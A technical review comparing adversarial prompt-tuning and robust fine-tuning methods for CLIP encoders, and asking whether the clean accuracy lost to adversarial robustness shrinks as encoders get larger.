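AdvPT lost little clean accuracy, but it gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew the prompt. Later methods resist such an attacker better, so their losses more fairly measure the accuracy given up for robustness. The evidence is mixed on whether those losses shrink on a stronger encoder. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, the loss on ImageNet relative to a hand-crafted prompt fell for two of three methods and barely changed for the third. From ViT-B/16 to the much larger ViT-L/14, robust methods did worse relative to a text-only prompt. Neither comparison includes a prompt tuned on clean images, so neither isolates the effect of training on attacked images. All these results are for the classes used in tuning.

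### How the later methods work

Unlike AdvPT, Li and colleagues' method, APT, recomputes its attacks as the prompt changes. With 16 images per class and a budget of 4/255, this raised robust accuracy from 12.3% to 20.2% and clean accuracy from 44.4% to 51.1%, compared with training on attacks against a fixed hand-crafted prompt. A better training procedure can therefore improve both, so a method's loss of clean accuracy partly reflects how well it trains. APT still needs a robust encoder, and its training sometimes collapsed on ordinary CLIP encoders.

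MoAPT (adversarial mixture prompt tuning, also known as AMPT), the method of Zhao and colleagues, learns several text prompts instead of one. A small network looks at the image's vector and decides how much weight each prompt should get. The text vector for class j then becomes

tⱼ(x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · g(prompt k, class j)

where g is the text encoder and the weights wₖ(x) sum to 1. Several short prompts worked better than one long prompt with as many adjustable numbers. On five datasets, four prompts of 16 vectors beat one prompt of 64 by 4.3 points of robust accuracy and 6.4 points of clean accuracy. Against APT, with all the training data from eleven datasets, MoAPT added 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 2.2 points under PGD. EuroSAT accounts for more than half of that gain in robustness.

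Both methods change only the text side. FAP, which Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, introduced, also inserts learned vectors among the image patches. A learned linear map turns these image prompts into text prompts, which ties the two together. FAP then minimises

CE(p(x), y) + λ · [cos(z, z′) + 1] · KL(p(x), p(x′))

where x′ is the attacked version of image x, z and z′ are the vectors the encoder produces for them, p gives the class probabilities and y is the correct class. The first term is the ordinary classification loss on clean images, which APT leaves out. The KL term penalises the model when its predictions for the clean and attacked images differ. The cosine factor is more unusual, because it rewards the model for keeping the two image vectors apart even as their predictions converge. Zhou and colleagues argue that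 forcing the image vectors themselves to match would sacrifice generalisation.

*Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces APD, which trains two copies of CLIP together, a teacher and a student, each with learned prompts in both encoders. The teacher trains only on clean images with the correct labels, while the student trains on attacked images to match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher also gets a small penalty for differing too much from the student. When Luo and colleagues increased this penalty, the student's clean accuracy gradually fell.

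On ViT-B/16, APD reached 75.7% clean accuracy, compared with 71.0% for similar prompts trained without a teacher. It was 4.6 points more robust under PGD. But most of the clean gain came from EuroSAT, where the version without a teacher scored 36.0%. On the other ten datasets, APD's clean accuracy was about 1 point higher on average.

NAP-Tuning, the follow-up to AdvPT by Zhang and colleagues, goes furthest beyond text prompts. It inserts small two-layer networks, called TokenRefiners, between the frozen layers of both encoders. Each network computes a correction that should move a distorted internal vector back towards its clean value, and it can leave an undistorted vector unchanged. Training emphasizes clean images at first and gradually gives more weight to attacked ones. An attack moved the encoder's final output by 1.96 under NAP-Tuning, against 3.58 for FAP, 5.01 for APD and 8.67 for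 untuned CLIP. NAP-Tuning is a borderline case of prompt tuning because the added networks transform the model's internal vectors directly.

### The loss at a single size

The comparison that best isolates how much clean accuracy is lost to robust tuning covers only one encoder. Li and colleagues tuned one set of prompts on clean images and another on attacked images, using the same robust ViT-B/32 and 16 images per class. At an attack strength of 4/255, averaged over eleven datasets, the prompts tuned on attacked images had 3.8 points lower clean accuracy and 6.9 points higher robust accuracy than those tuned on clean images, a loss of a little over half a point for each point gained.

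The rate varies widely between datasets. On EuroSAT, the robust prompt lost 4.4 points and gained 16.8, while on Stanford Cars it lost 7.9 and gained only 4.9. These figures exclude the clean accuracy lost in making the encoder robust.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the strength of the training attack. Zhang and colleagues trained NAP-Tuning with budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, apparently on Flowers102. Clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 94.2% and then 87.5%, while accuracy under a 4/255 attack rose from 17.1% to 38.1% and then 55.9%. Most of the loss came with the last increase in the budget. The encoder comparisons below all use a budget of 1/255, so they could miss a difference that appears only at larger budgets.

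### From ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16

Zhang and colleagues tested FAP, APD and NAP-Tuning on two ordinary CLIP encoders, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, with 16 training images per class and attacks of 1/255. Each cell lists the ViT-B/32 result first.

| Prompt | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Loss against hand-crafted prompt, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, 11 datasets | AutoAttack, 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted | 62.0% → 66.7% | – | 62.0% → 65.3% | 0.1% → 0.0% |
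| FAP | 53.8% → 60.1% | 8.2 → 6.6 points | 61.1% → 68.5% | 12.7% → 16.1% |
| APD | 53.1% → 57.7% | 8.9 → 9.0 points | 62.4% → 67.5% | 11.7% → 13.6% |
| NAP-Tuning | 48.9% → 57.6% | 13.1 → 9.1 points | 69.1% → 73.5% | 44.0% → 48.9% |

The ImageNet losses follow the same pattern when measured in log-odds. They fell from 0.34 to 0.29 for FAP and from 0.53 to 0.39 for NAP-Tuning, but rose slightly for APD, from 0.37 to 0.38. The smaller losses are therefore not due only to ViT-B/16's higher starting accuracy.

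However, the ImageNet test used only 1,000 images, so the sampling error on a change in these losses is probably around 2 points. FAP's improvement of 1.6 points could easily be chance. NAP-Tuning's improvement of 4 points is more convincing, especially as it lost less clean accuracy on ViT-B/16 without becoming less robust. Its ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 20.9% to 28.3%.

Results on the other datasets are similarly uneven. Relative to the hand-crafted prompt, clean accuracy was better on ViT-B/16 than on ViT-B/32 for nine of the eleven datasets with FAP, eight with NAP-Tuning and five with APD. Food101 was an exception for NAP-Tuning, whose loss grew from 20.2 points on ViT-B/32 to 25.2 on ViT-B/16. The hand-crafted prompt already works well on Food101, so there is less to learn from the labels and the damage from training on attacked images is easier to see.

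On average over the eleven datasets, most of the robust prompts were more accurate on clean images than the hand-crafted prompt. FAP went from 0.9 points behind it on ViT-B/32 to 3.2 ahead on ViT-B/16. APD's lead grew from 0.4 points to 2.2, and NAP-Tuning's from 7.1 to 8.2. But these averages combine the accuracy gained from labelled examples with the accuracy lost to robustness, and one dataset can change them a lot. EuroSAT alone accounts for more than 40% of FAP's improvement and more than 60% of APD's.

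AdvPT is a rough substitute for the missing clean-tuned baseline, because it learned from the same labels and gained almost no robustness. Measured against AdvPT's clean accuracy, the average loss fell between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 from 12.2 points to 5.4 for FAP, from 10.9 to 6.4 for APD and from 4.2 to 0.4 for NAP-Tuning. These results suggest that better encoders lose less accuracy, but part of the apparent improvement comes from a weak baseline on ViT-B/16. AdvPT did worse there than on ViT-B/32 on four datasets, including a drop of 10 points on EuroSAT.

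Results for the same method can differ more between laboratories than between encoders. Luo and colleagues also ran FAP on ViT-B/16 with 16 images per class, the same eleven datasets and the same budget. They reached 75.3% clean accuracy and 45.3% under PGD, whereas Zhang and colleagues reached 68.5% and 37.8%. One likely reason is that Luo and colleagues used a two-step attack in training, while Zhang and colleagues used five steps. Zhang and colleagues report that FAP and APD have trouble converging when the training attack is stronger. If so, some of the accuracy losses in the table come from unstable training, and the difference between encoders may partly reflect which one happened to train better.

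ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 differ in patch size but have nearly the same number of parameters, so this comparison would not show that *larger* models lose less accuracy even if it were fully reliable.

### A 2026 method with no loss on ImageNet

The loss against a hand-crafted prompt may also disappear without a change of encoder. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, let the image and text sides of CLIP adjust each other for every image. The process has four steps:

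1. The text encoder produces class vectors from a hand-crafted prompt.
2. A small trained network turns those vectors into prompts for the image encoder, which then processes the image.
3. A second network uses the resulting image vector to adjust the text prompt, and the model compares the image with the adjusted class vectors.
4. The model repeats this for 32 randomly altered views of the image and combines the predictions, giving more weight to views that agree with the others.

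After tuning on ImageNet, the method classified 66.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 59.7% for the hand-crafted prompt and 55.2% for FAP. Under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255, it scored 58.4%, while FAP scored 22.3%. The encoder was probably ViT-B/32, because the hand-crafted prompt's 59.7% is closer to the ViT-B/32 figure in the table above than to the ViT-B/16 figure.

A gain of 6 points in clean accuracy along with such high robustness would mean that this method loses no clean accuracy relative to the hand-crafted baseline. The robustness result should be treated with some caution, though, because ten steps is a short attack on a defence that uses random views. Liu and colleagues rightly assume an attacker with access to every part of the system, but each gradient may reflect different views from those in the final prediction, so attackers usually need to average over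 many random draws to get a reliable direction. Some of the gain in clean accuracy may also come from combining 32 views, which could be done with a clean-tuned prompt too.

### From ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14

Testing the effect of model size requires an encoder with more parameters, but the APT paper and its supplement have no results on ViT-L/14 or anything larger. Besides ViT-B/32, Li and colleagues tested only ResNet50, a convolutional network. At 1/255, APT raised clean accuracy over the hand-crafted prompt by nearly the same amount on both encoders, 20.9 points on ResNet50 and 21.3 on ViT-B/32. This comparison also lacks a clean-tuned baseline.

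Luo and colleagues tested APD on ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, two CLIP encoders without adversarial training. They compared it with FAP and with three simpler versions of adversarial prompt tuning, which put prompts in the text encoder, the image encoder or both. The table gives averages over eleven datasets, first for ViT-B/16 and then for ViT-L/14.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Difference from text-only prompt | PGD, 100 steps, 1/255 |
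|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt only | 74.4% → 82.9% | – | 3.9% → 38.0% |
| Image prompt only | 73.6% → 75.6% | −0.8 → −7.3 points | 39.7% → 48.5% |
| Both prompts | 71.0% → 78.5% | −3.4 → −4.4 points | 43.8% → 69.2% |
| FAP | 75.3% → 78.7% | +0.9 → −4.2 points | 45.3% → 70.0% |
| APD | 75.7% → 81.6% | +1.3 → −1.3 points | 48.4% → 73.5% |

Every method gained clean accuracy on the larger encoder, ViT-L/14, but the text-only prompt gained the most. The four more robust methods all did worse relative to it, contrary to the scaling claim. This relative decline would look even steeper in log-odds, because accuracies on ViT-L/14 are closer to 100%.

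Another explanation for much of the decline is that prompts in the image encoder give a method more freedom to adapt to specialised images, which may benefit a small encoder more. On FGVC Aircraft, the text-only prompt improved from 29.4% on ViT-B/16 to 47.4% on ViT-L/14, while FAP improved from 50.3% to 56.3%. FAP's lead shrank from 20.9 points to 8.9, perhaps because the larger encoder already recognised more aircraft without image prompts. The averages can't separate this effect from a growing loss of accuracy from robustness.

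EuroSAT distorts the averages here too. Between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, FAP's accuracy on it fell from 85.8% to 62.1%, while the text-only prompt's rose from 72.2% to 83.0%. That reversal accounts for about 60% of FAP's decline relative to the text-only prompt. The losses on ImageNet changed much less. FAP trailed the text-only prompt by about 6.6 points on ViT-B/16 and 6.2 on ViT-L/14, and APD trailed it by about 3.3 and 4.1. These figures are calculated from the reported averages where necessary. In log-odds, both losses grew slightly.

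The set-up may also have put the larger model at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues inserted prompts to a depth of 12 layers in all their experiments, which covers every layer of ViT-B/16's image encoder but only half of the 24 in ViT-L/14's. On ViT-B/16, prompting more layers made APD steadily more robust, so ViT-L/14 might have done better with prompts in all its layers.

Measured robustness is much higher on the larger encoder, but the figures are hard to trust. Even the text-only prompt rose from 3.9% to 38.0% under PGD, although it does nothing to protect the image encoder. This suggests that the attack was too weak on ViT-L/14. Each step was as large as the whole budget, so the attack could make only coarse adjustments. Luo and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on ViT-B/16, where every method did much worse than under PGD and the text-only prompt fell to nearly zero on many datasets. Without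 the same test on ViT-L/14, the results don't reliably show how much robustness the larger encoder gained for the clean accuracy it lost.

APD's training produces something close to the missing baseline. Its teacher has the same encoder, kinds of prompts and labels as the student, but it trains on clean images. In one variant, Luo and colleagues tuned the teacher first and then froze it, so the student could not influence it. The difference in clean accuracy between that teacher and its student would be a good estimate of how much accuracy the model loses by becoming robust, but the main results give only the student's accuracy.

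## Does a larger CLIP lose less on classes it was not tuned on?

Robust tuning can lower accuracy more on new classes than on familiar ones. Chen and colleagues measured the loss on new classes for two robust encoders, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. With APT, clean accuracy was 12.6 points lower than with a hand-crafted prompt on the smaller encoder and 9.4 points lower on the larger. Three other methods lost much less than APT at both sizes and showed no clear benefit from the larger encoder. The two encoders may also have had different adversarial training. Among encoders of the same size, differences in training changed some of these losses more than the move to ViT-L/14 did.

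### Robustness that does not carry over

On Flowers102, APT doubled clean accuracy on the base classes but halved it on the new ones, from 38.9% to 19.7%. To see how this kind of damage develops, Chen and colleagues tracked the cross-entropy error of an APT prompt during training on Caltech101. On attacked test images, the error stayed roughly level for base classes but rose for new ones as training went on. The gap in error between attacked and clean images also stayed nearly constant for base classes and kept growing for new ones.

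Chen and colleagues call this "robust generalization overfitting". It differs from the robust overfitting already known from adversarial training, in which a model gets worse on attacked test images of the classes it trained on. Here, the prompt does not get worse on those images, so a developer who tested only the training classes would miss the problem.

The pattern appeared at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and with training runs of 50 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data), though its size varied. Chen and colleagues trained APT for 200 epochs with 16 images per class but FAP for only 10 epochs, so some of FAP's advantage on new classes may come from stopping sooner. Training every model for the same number of epochs could also skew comparisons between model sizes, if a larger encoder overfits faster or slower than a smaller one. The training curves cover only ViT-B/32,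 so they can't show whether it does.

### A shortcut in two dimensions

Chen and colleagues blame shortcuts, which are features that help to classify attacked images of the base classes but not of other classes. They illustrate this with artificial data in which each example has two features, one semantic and one a shortcut. In the base classes, positive examples cluster around (1.5, 3.0) and negative ones around (−1.5, −3.0), so the shortcut separates them twice as widely as the semantic feature. In the new classes, the shortcut's sign flips, so positive examples cluster around (1.5, −3.0) and negative ones around (−1.5, 3.0).

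Suppose a classifier gives the semantic feature a weight of w₁ and the shortcut a weight of w₂, and labels an example positive when the weighted sum is above zero. A typical positive example scores 1.5w₁ + 3w₂ in the base classes and 1.5w₁ − 3w₂ in the new ones. So w₁ must be more than twice w₂ for the classifier to get the new classes right. But among weight vectors of the same length, the one that separates the base classes most widely has w₂ twice as large as w₁.

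Training on attacks makes this worse. If the attacker can shift each feature by up to ε, the best weights for the base classes are proportional to (1.5 − ε, 3 − ε). At ε = 0.5, the shortcut gets 2.5 times the weight of the semantic feature. The attack removes a larger share of the weaker signal, so the classifier relies more on the stronger one. In the experiment, standard adversarial tuning gave high robust accuracy on the base classes but 0% on the new ones.

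The failure is total because the shortcut was deliberately reversed. A real shortcut is more likely to be irrelevant to a new class than to be misleading, and APT prompts on real images lose only some of their accuracy.

### Decoy prompts

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is ADAPT, short for adversarial disentangled prompt tuning. (Eskandar and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated method.) ADAPT learns a target prompt, which it keeps, and a small pool of decoy prompts, which it discards after training. The decoys are meant to pick up shortcuts so that the target can avoid them. Each training step has three parts:

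1. PGD attacks the training images using the current target prompt.
2. ADAPT picks one decoy at random and adjusts it to reduce CE(x′, t_d, y) + α · cos(t_d, t_H).
3. ADAPT adjusts the target to reduce CE(x′, t, y) + β · ‖t − t_H‖₁ + λ · cos²(t̄, t̄_d).

Here x′ is again an attacked image, t, t_d and t_H are the text vectors from the target, decoy and hand-crafted prompts, and a bar marks an average over classes. The decoy is trained to classify attacked images while moving away from the hand-crafted prompt, which stands in for general meaning. The target is trained on the same task, but its loss penalizes moving away from the hand-crafted prompt (the β term) and pointing along the same line as the decoy (the λ term). A second version, ADAPT-M, also puts learned prompts in the image encoder, as FAP does.

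On ViT-B/32 at 4/255, ADAPT raised average clean accuracy on the new classes of eleven datasets from APT's 30.1% to 39.0%, and robust accuracy from 11.0% to 15.7%. It also did slightly better on base classes. Without the λ term, the decoys can't influence the target, and the method reduces to APT with a penalty for moving away from the hand-crafted prompt. That simpler method reached 37.5% clean and 13.2% robust accuracy. The penalty therefore accounts for 7.4 of the 8.9 points gained in clean accuracy and about half of the gain in robust accuracy, and the decoys account for the rest.

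Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new classes. They split each image vector into a semantic part and a shortcut part of length at most B, and assume that the hand-crafted text vectors contain no shortcut part. Suppose those vectors classify the semantic part correctly by a margin of at least γ on all but a fraction ζ of images. The tuned prompt then errs on at most a fraction ζ of new-class images, provided that

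γ > 2ε_sem + 2B · ε_U

where ε_sem is the furthest that any class's text vector has moved from its hand-crafted version, and ε_U is the largest shortcut part in any tuned text vector. The proof adds up the worst cases. Moving two text vectors can reduce the correct class's lead over a rival by at most 2ε_sem, and the shortcut can reduce it by at most 2B · ε_U, so the lead stays positive.

The guarantee is weak because ζ can't be smaller than the hand-crafted prompt's error rate. On ViT-B/32, that prompt misclassifies 58% of clean images from new classes. The theorem limits how much tuning can increase the error, and only when the prompt has moved very little. A larger encoder could allow more movement if it separated classes by a wider margin, but Chen and colleagues did not measure the margin γ at either size.

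They tested whether real CLIP vectors split in this way on DTD, the texture dataset. They trained a projection to pick out the part of each image vector that helps classify attacked images of base classes, then classified images using that part and the remainder separately. The first part gave 37.3% clean accuracy on base classes and 22.5% on new ones, while the remainder gave 19.9% and 30.6%. This supports the idea that some features transfer better than others. But the complete vector scored 34.3% on new classes in the main experiment, more than either part, so the supposed shortcuts probably also contain information needed to recognize new classes.

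### An earlier remedy

Two years before, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, had tried to reduce overfitting with a frozen copy of CLIP as a guide. Their method, CAPT, learns prompts in both encoders and minimises

CE(p(x), y) + 100 · [(1 − a) · KL(p(x′), p(x)) + a · KL(p(x′), p₀(x))]

where p gives the tuned model's class probabilities and p₀ the frozen model's. The first KL term, like the one in FAP, keeps the tuned model's predictions on clean and attacked images close together. The second pulls its predictions on attacked images towards the frozen model's predictions on clean ones, which tuning can't distort. The weight a is supposed to favour whichever model is more reliable on the image. The published formula does the opposite, giving the frozen model more weight when its error is larger, so it may be missing a minus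 sign.

Yang and colleagues tested CAPT only on ViT-B/32. They tuned on ImageNet and tested on ten other datasets, rather than splitting each dataset into base and new classes. At 4/255, CAPT averaged 48.7% clean accuracy and 19.7% robust accuracy on those ten datasets, compared with 32.5% and 12.1% for APT and 32.3% and 10.3% for the hand-crafted prompt. Removing the frozen guide lowered CAPT's averages only slightly, to 48.0% and 17.5%. On EuroSAT, whose satellite photographs look very different from ImageNet's images, CAPT had lower clean accuracy than the hand-crafted prompt, 13.2% against 20.3%.

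The overall gain is surprisingly large. Accuracy on Stanford Cars, for example, rose from 10.3% to 40.7% without any tuning on cars. In a similar test by Chen and colleagues, FAP, which also adds prompts to both encoders, scored 1.5 points below the hand-crafted prompt. Either CAPT's image prompts undid much of the damage from the encoder's adversarial training, or the experiments differed in some way the paper does not describe.

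CAPT provides a rare comparison with a clean-tuned baseline, though on classes the prompts were tuned on. On Stanford Cars with 16 images per class, prompts tuned only on clean images reached 75.0% clean and 8.5% robust accuracy. With the full CAPT objective, they reached 76.1% and 35.7%, so robustness improved with no loss of clean accuracy. These figures come from an ablation with no stated attack budget, and they match neither of the results that Yang and colleagues report for the same dataset at 1/255 and 4/255.

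### From ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14

Chen and colleagues tested four tuning methods on both encoder sizes at 4/255, with 16 images per base class and ten datasets (ImageNet excluded). For ViT-B/32, they divided the sum of ten results by eleven, so their published averages are too low. The table corrects these averages using the individual results. Brackets show the change in points from the hand-crafted prompt, calculated before rounding. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD.

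| Prompt | Clean, new classes, ViT-B/32 | Clean, new classes, ViT-L/14 | Robust, new classes, ViT-B/32 | Robust, new classes, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted | 41.9% | 54.1% | 16.4% | 40.0% |
| APT | 29.3% (−12.6) | 44.7% (−9.4) | 10.8% (−5.6) | 32.5% (−7.6) |
| FAP | 40.0% (−1.9) | 50.8% (−3.3) | 16.5% (+0.1) | 38.8% (−1.3) |
| ADAPT | 38.5% (−3.3) | 50.3% (−3.8) | 15.8% (−0.5) | 38.0% (−2.0) |
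| ADAPT-M | 41.6% (−0.3) | 54.2% (+0.1) | 18.1% (+1.7) | 40.8% (+0.8) |

The same error could affect the ViT-L/14 averages, but the individual results needed to check them are not published. If it does, all the ViT-L/14 figures should be a tenth higher, and APT would lose 10.4 points of clean accuracy instead of 9.4, which is still less than it loses on ViT-B/32.

Only APT loses clearly less clean accuracy on the larger encoder. Its loss falls from 30% to 17% of the hand-crafted prompt's accuracy. FAP's loss grows from 4.5% to 6.1%, and ADAPT's shrinks a little, from 8.0% to 7.1%. In log-odds, calculated roughly from the averages, the loss also falls for APT (from 0.55 to 0.38), rises for FAP (from 0.08 to 0.13) and hardly changes for ADAPT.

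The changes for the other three methods are too small to interpret with confidence. FAP's average loss of 1.9 points on ViT-B/32 averages large gains and losses across individual datasets. FAP gained 17.0 points on the new classes of Stanford Cars and 12.4 on those of EuroSAT, but lost 15.5 on those of UCF101 and 13.6 on those of Pets. A different result on one dataset could easily shift the average by as much as changing the encoder did.

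Even for APT, the answer depends on the measure:

| Measure for APT | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy lost on new classes | 12.6 points | 9.4 points |
| The same loss as a share of hand-crafted accuracy | 30% | 17% |
| Robust accuracy lost on new classes | 5.6 points | 7.6 points |
| The same loss as a share of hand-crafted accuracy | 34% | 19% |
| Clean–robust gap on base classes | 31.3 points | 16.0 points |
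| Clean accuracy on base classes minus clean accuracy on new classes | 30.7 points | 31.3 points |

The larger encoder loses more points of robust accuracy but a smaller share of it, because it starts with far more. The gap between clean and robust accuracy also halves there, but it falls from 29.6 points to 13.8 even with the hand-crafted prompt, and APT makes it slightly wider on both encoders. The narrower gap is therefore not due to APT and is not strong support for the scaling claim.

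The gap between base and new classes hardly changes with a larger CLIP, so the larger model doesn't help someone who wants a prompt to work equally well on both. APT loses less on new classes with ViT-L/14 than with ViT-B/32, but it also gains more on base classes (26.7 points instead of 15.4).

These comparisons also lack a baseline tuned on clean images. Yang and colleagues point out that CoOp prompts overfit to their training classes too. If the larger encoder mainly reduces that ordinary overfitting, APT's improvement has little to do with robustness.

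### How much depends on the encoder's training?

For ViT-B/32, Chen and colleagues used encoders trained with TeCoA, as Li and colleagues had. The experiments at 4/255 and 1/255 must have used different encoders, because the hand-crafted prompt's clean accuracy on new classes is 41.9% in the former and 55.2% in the latter, and the test attack can't affect clean accuracy. Presumably each encoder was trained at the same budget as the experiments that used it.

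For ViT-L/14, Chen and colleagues mention only a "larger TeCoA model" and give neither the checkpoint nor the perturbation budget used to train it. The checkpoint probably comes from the group behind *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which has released TeCoA versions of ViT-L/14 trained at 2/255 and at 4/255. The 2/255 version would have lost less clean accuracy before prompt tuning began than the 4/255 version. Even with equal budgets, the two model sizes could differ in the strength of the training attack or the length of training. They also differ in patch size.

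Results from different ViT-B/32 encoders give an idea of how much this matters. The next table shows the change in points in clean accuracy on new classes, relative to the hand-crafted prompt. The budget refers to the attacks used in prompt tuning and testing. The averages at 1/255 are calculated from the individual results for the same ten datasets.

| Encoder and budget | Hand-crafted prompt, clean / robust | APT | FAP | ADAPT | ADAPT-M |
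|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, TeCoA, 4/255 | 41.9% / 16.4% | −12.6 | −1.9 | −3.3 | −0.3 |
| ViT-B/32, TeCoA, 1/255 | 55.2% / 41.4% | −12.3 | +1.4 | −4.9 | +6.3 |
| ViT-B/32, FARE, 4/255 | 51.8% / 21.0% | −11.6 | −6.5 | −3.5 | −1.4 |
| ViT-L/14, TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.1% / 40.0% | −9.4 | −3.3 | −3.8 | +0.1 |

FAP's result varies by almost 8 points across the three ViT-B/32 rows, from a gain of 1.4 to a loss of 6.5, but differs by only 1.4 points between the two sizes at 4/255. ADAPT-M's result also varies more within one size than between the two. For these methods, the data are not enough to separate the effect of size from the effects of the encoder's training and the attack budget.

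APT's loss is steadier, at 11.6 to 12.6 points on all the ViT-B/32 encoders and 9.4 on ViT-L/14. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a larger encoder helps, though it comes from a single ViT-L/14 encoder. Measured as a share of accuracy with hand-crafted prompts, however, much of APT's improvement is possible without a larger model. On ViT-B/32, the loss falls from 30% with TeCoA to 22% with FARE, compared with 17% on ViT-L/14.

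The second and fourth rows can be compared at roughly equal robustness because, with the hand-crafted prompt, ViT-L/14 at 4/255 has almost the same clean and robust accuracy on new classes as ViT-B/32 at 1/255. The two methods that tune only text prompts lose less on the larger encoder. APT loses 9.4 points instead of 12.3, and ADAPT loses 3.8 instead of 4.9. The two methods that also tune image prompts do worse on the larger encoder. FAP loses 3.3 points instead of gaining 1.4, and ADAPT-M's gain almost disappears.

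One possible reason, as in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, is that the image prompts covered a smaller share of the larger encoder's layers (9 of 24 instead of 9 of 12, if Chen and colleagues kept the same depth). The larger encoder is also more robust, keeping 74% of its correct answers on new classes under attack at 4/255, compared with 39% for ViT-B/32. Some of that difference may come from better adversarial training rather than size. Chen and colleagues also did not run AutoAttack on ViT-L/14, so its robust accuracy could be overstated.

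Pretraining data may also confound the FARE comparison. The public FARE version of ViT-B/32 started from a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, according to its model card, *FARE4 ViT B 32 laion2B s34B b79K* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). If Chen and colleagues used that version, their FARE and TeCoA results differ in pretraining data as well as in adversarial training.

They also tested OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, which was trained on LAION-2B too, but reported no hand-crafted baseline for it. APT reached 69.8% clean accuracy on base classes and 39.1% on new ones, and ADAPT raised accuracy on new classes to 47.1%. These results probably don't come from an ordinary OpenCLIP encoder, because APT's robust accuracy on base classes was 35.4% at 4/255, which is implausibly high for an encoder without adversarial training. All the OpenCLIP figures are also within 1.5 points of those for FARE, so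 the two tests may have used closely related encoders or even the same one.

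## What happens when the encoder's weights are tuned as well?

The prompt-tuning experiments stop at ViT-L/14, so they don't show whether larger models lose even less accuracy. Other researchers have trained the image encoder itself on attacked images, using encoders of up to about a billion parameters. At about the same robust accuracy, ViT-L/14 lost much less clean accuracy than ViT-B/32, which supports the scaling claim better than any prompt-tuning result does. The trend doesn't hold beyond ViT-L/14. On ImageNet, the loss was close to zero for ViT-H/14 but larger for ViT-g/14, and on 13 other datasets it grew with each increase in size. Broader training data may help as much as size does. These results apply only partly to prompt tuning, because a frozen encoder with learned prompts loses more clean accuracy and gains less robustness than an encoder whose weights can change.

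### Two ways to train a robust encoder

Most of the robust encoders in the prompt-tuning studies come from TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023. TeCoA attacks labelled ImageNet images and adjusts the image encoder to match each attacked image to the text of its correct class. The goal is

min over φ of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + δ)

where φ is the image encoder and p is CLIP's softmax probability for the correct class yᵢ of image xᵢ. APT has the same objective, but it changes the prompt and leaves the encoder alone.

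FARE, the method that *Robust CLIP* introduced, needs neither labels nor text. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains the new encoder to give an attacked image the same vector that the original gives the clean image:

min over φ of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(xᵢ + δ) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖²

TeCoA's loss involves only the text vectors of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The encoder can therefore lower it by distorting features that those classes don't need, such as the details that distinguish one car model from another. FARE penalises any movement away from the original vector, whatever classes it affects. *Robust CLIP* also proves that, for any text vector t,

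|cos(φ(x), t) − cos(φ₀(x), t)| ≤ 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

If the new vector for a clean image stays close to the old one, the image matches every label about as well as before, including labels not used in training. However, FARE enforces this closeness only on ImageNet photographs.

The table shows the results for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with hand-crafted prompts. The robust accuracies come from the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

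| Encoder and training budget | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, 13 other datasets | Robust at 2/255, ImageNet | Robust at 2/255, 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 62.3% | 43.6% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 43.1% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 60.6% | 42.3% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 52.4% | 45.9% |

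With a training budget of 2/255, TeCoA gained 5.3 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, whose labels it had learned from, and lost 13.1 points on other datasets. FARE lost 0.7 points on ImageNet and 6.1 on the others. On Stanford Cars, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA but only to 70.5% with FARE. But on EuroSAT, whose images look nothing like ImageNet's, accuracy fell from 62.6% to about 26% with either method.

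ImageNet accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of what these methods lose, especially for TeCoA.

### From ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14

*Robust CLIP* also reports FARE results for ViT-B/32, from the experiments used to choose the training settings for the larger encoder. Both encoders were trained on the same images, with the same learning rate and ten attack steps per image. The log-odds for the 13 datasets are approximate because they are calculated from the averages.

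| | ViT-B/32, trained at 4/255 | ViT-L/14, trained at 4/255 | ViT-L/14, trained at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ImageNet | 62.2% → 51.1% | 74.9% → 70.4% | 74.9% → 74.2% |
| Loss in points (log-odds) | 11.1 (0.45) | 4.5 (0.23) | 0.7 (0.04) |
| Clean, 13 other datasets | 64.1% → 48.6% | 73.1% → 61.1% | 73.1% → 67.0% |
| Loss in points (log-odds) | 15.5 (0.64) | 12.0 (0.55) | 6.1 (0.29) |
| Robust at 4/255, ImageNet | 14.8% | 33.3% | 16.6% |
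| Robust at 4/255, 13 other datasets | 21.9% | 32.4% | 20.5% |

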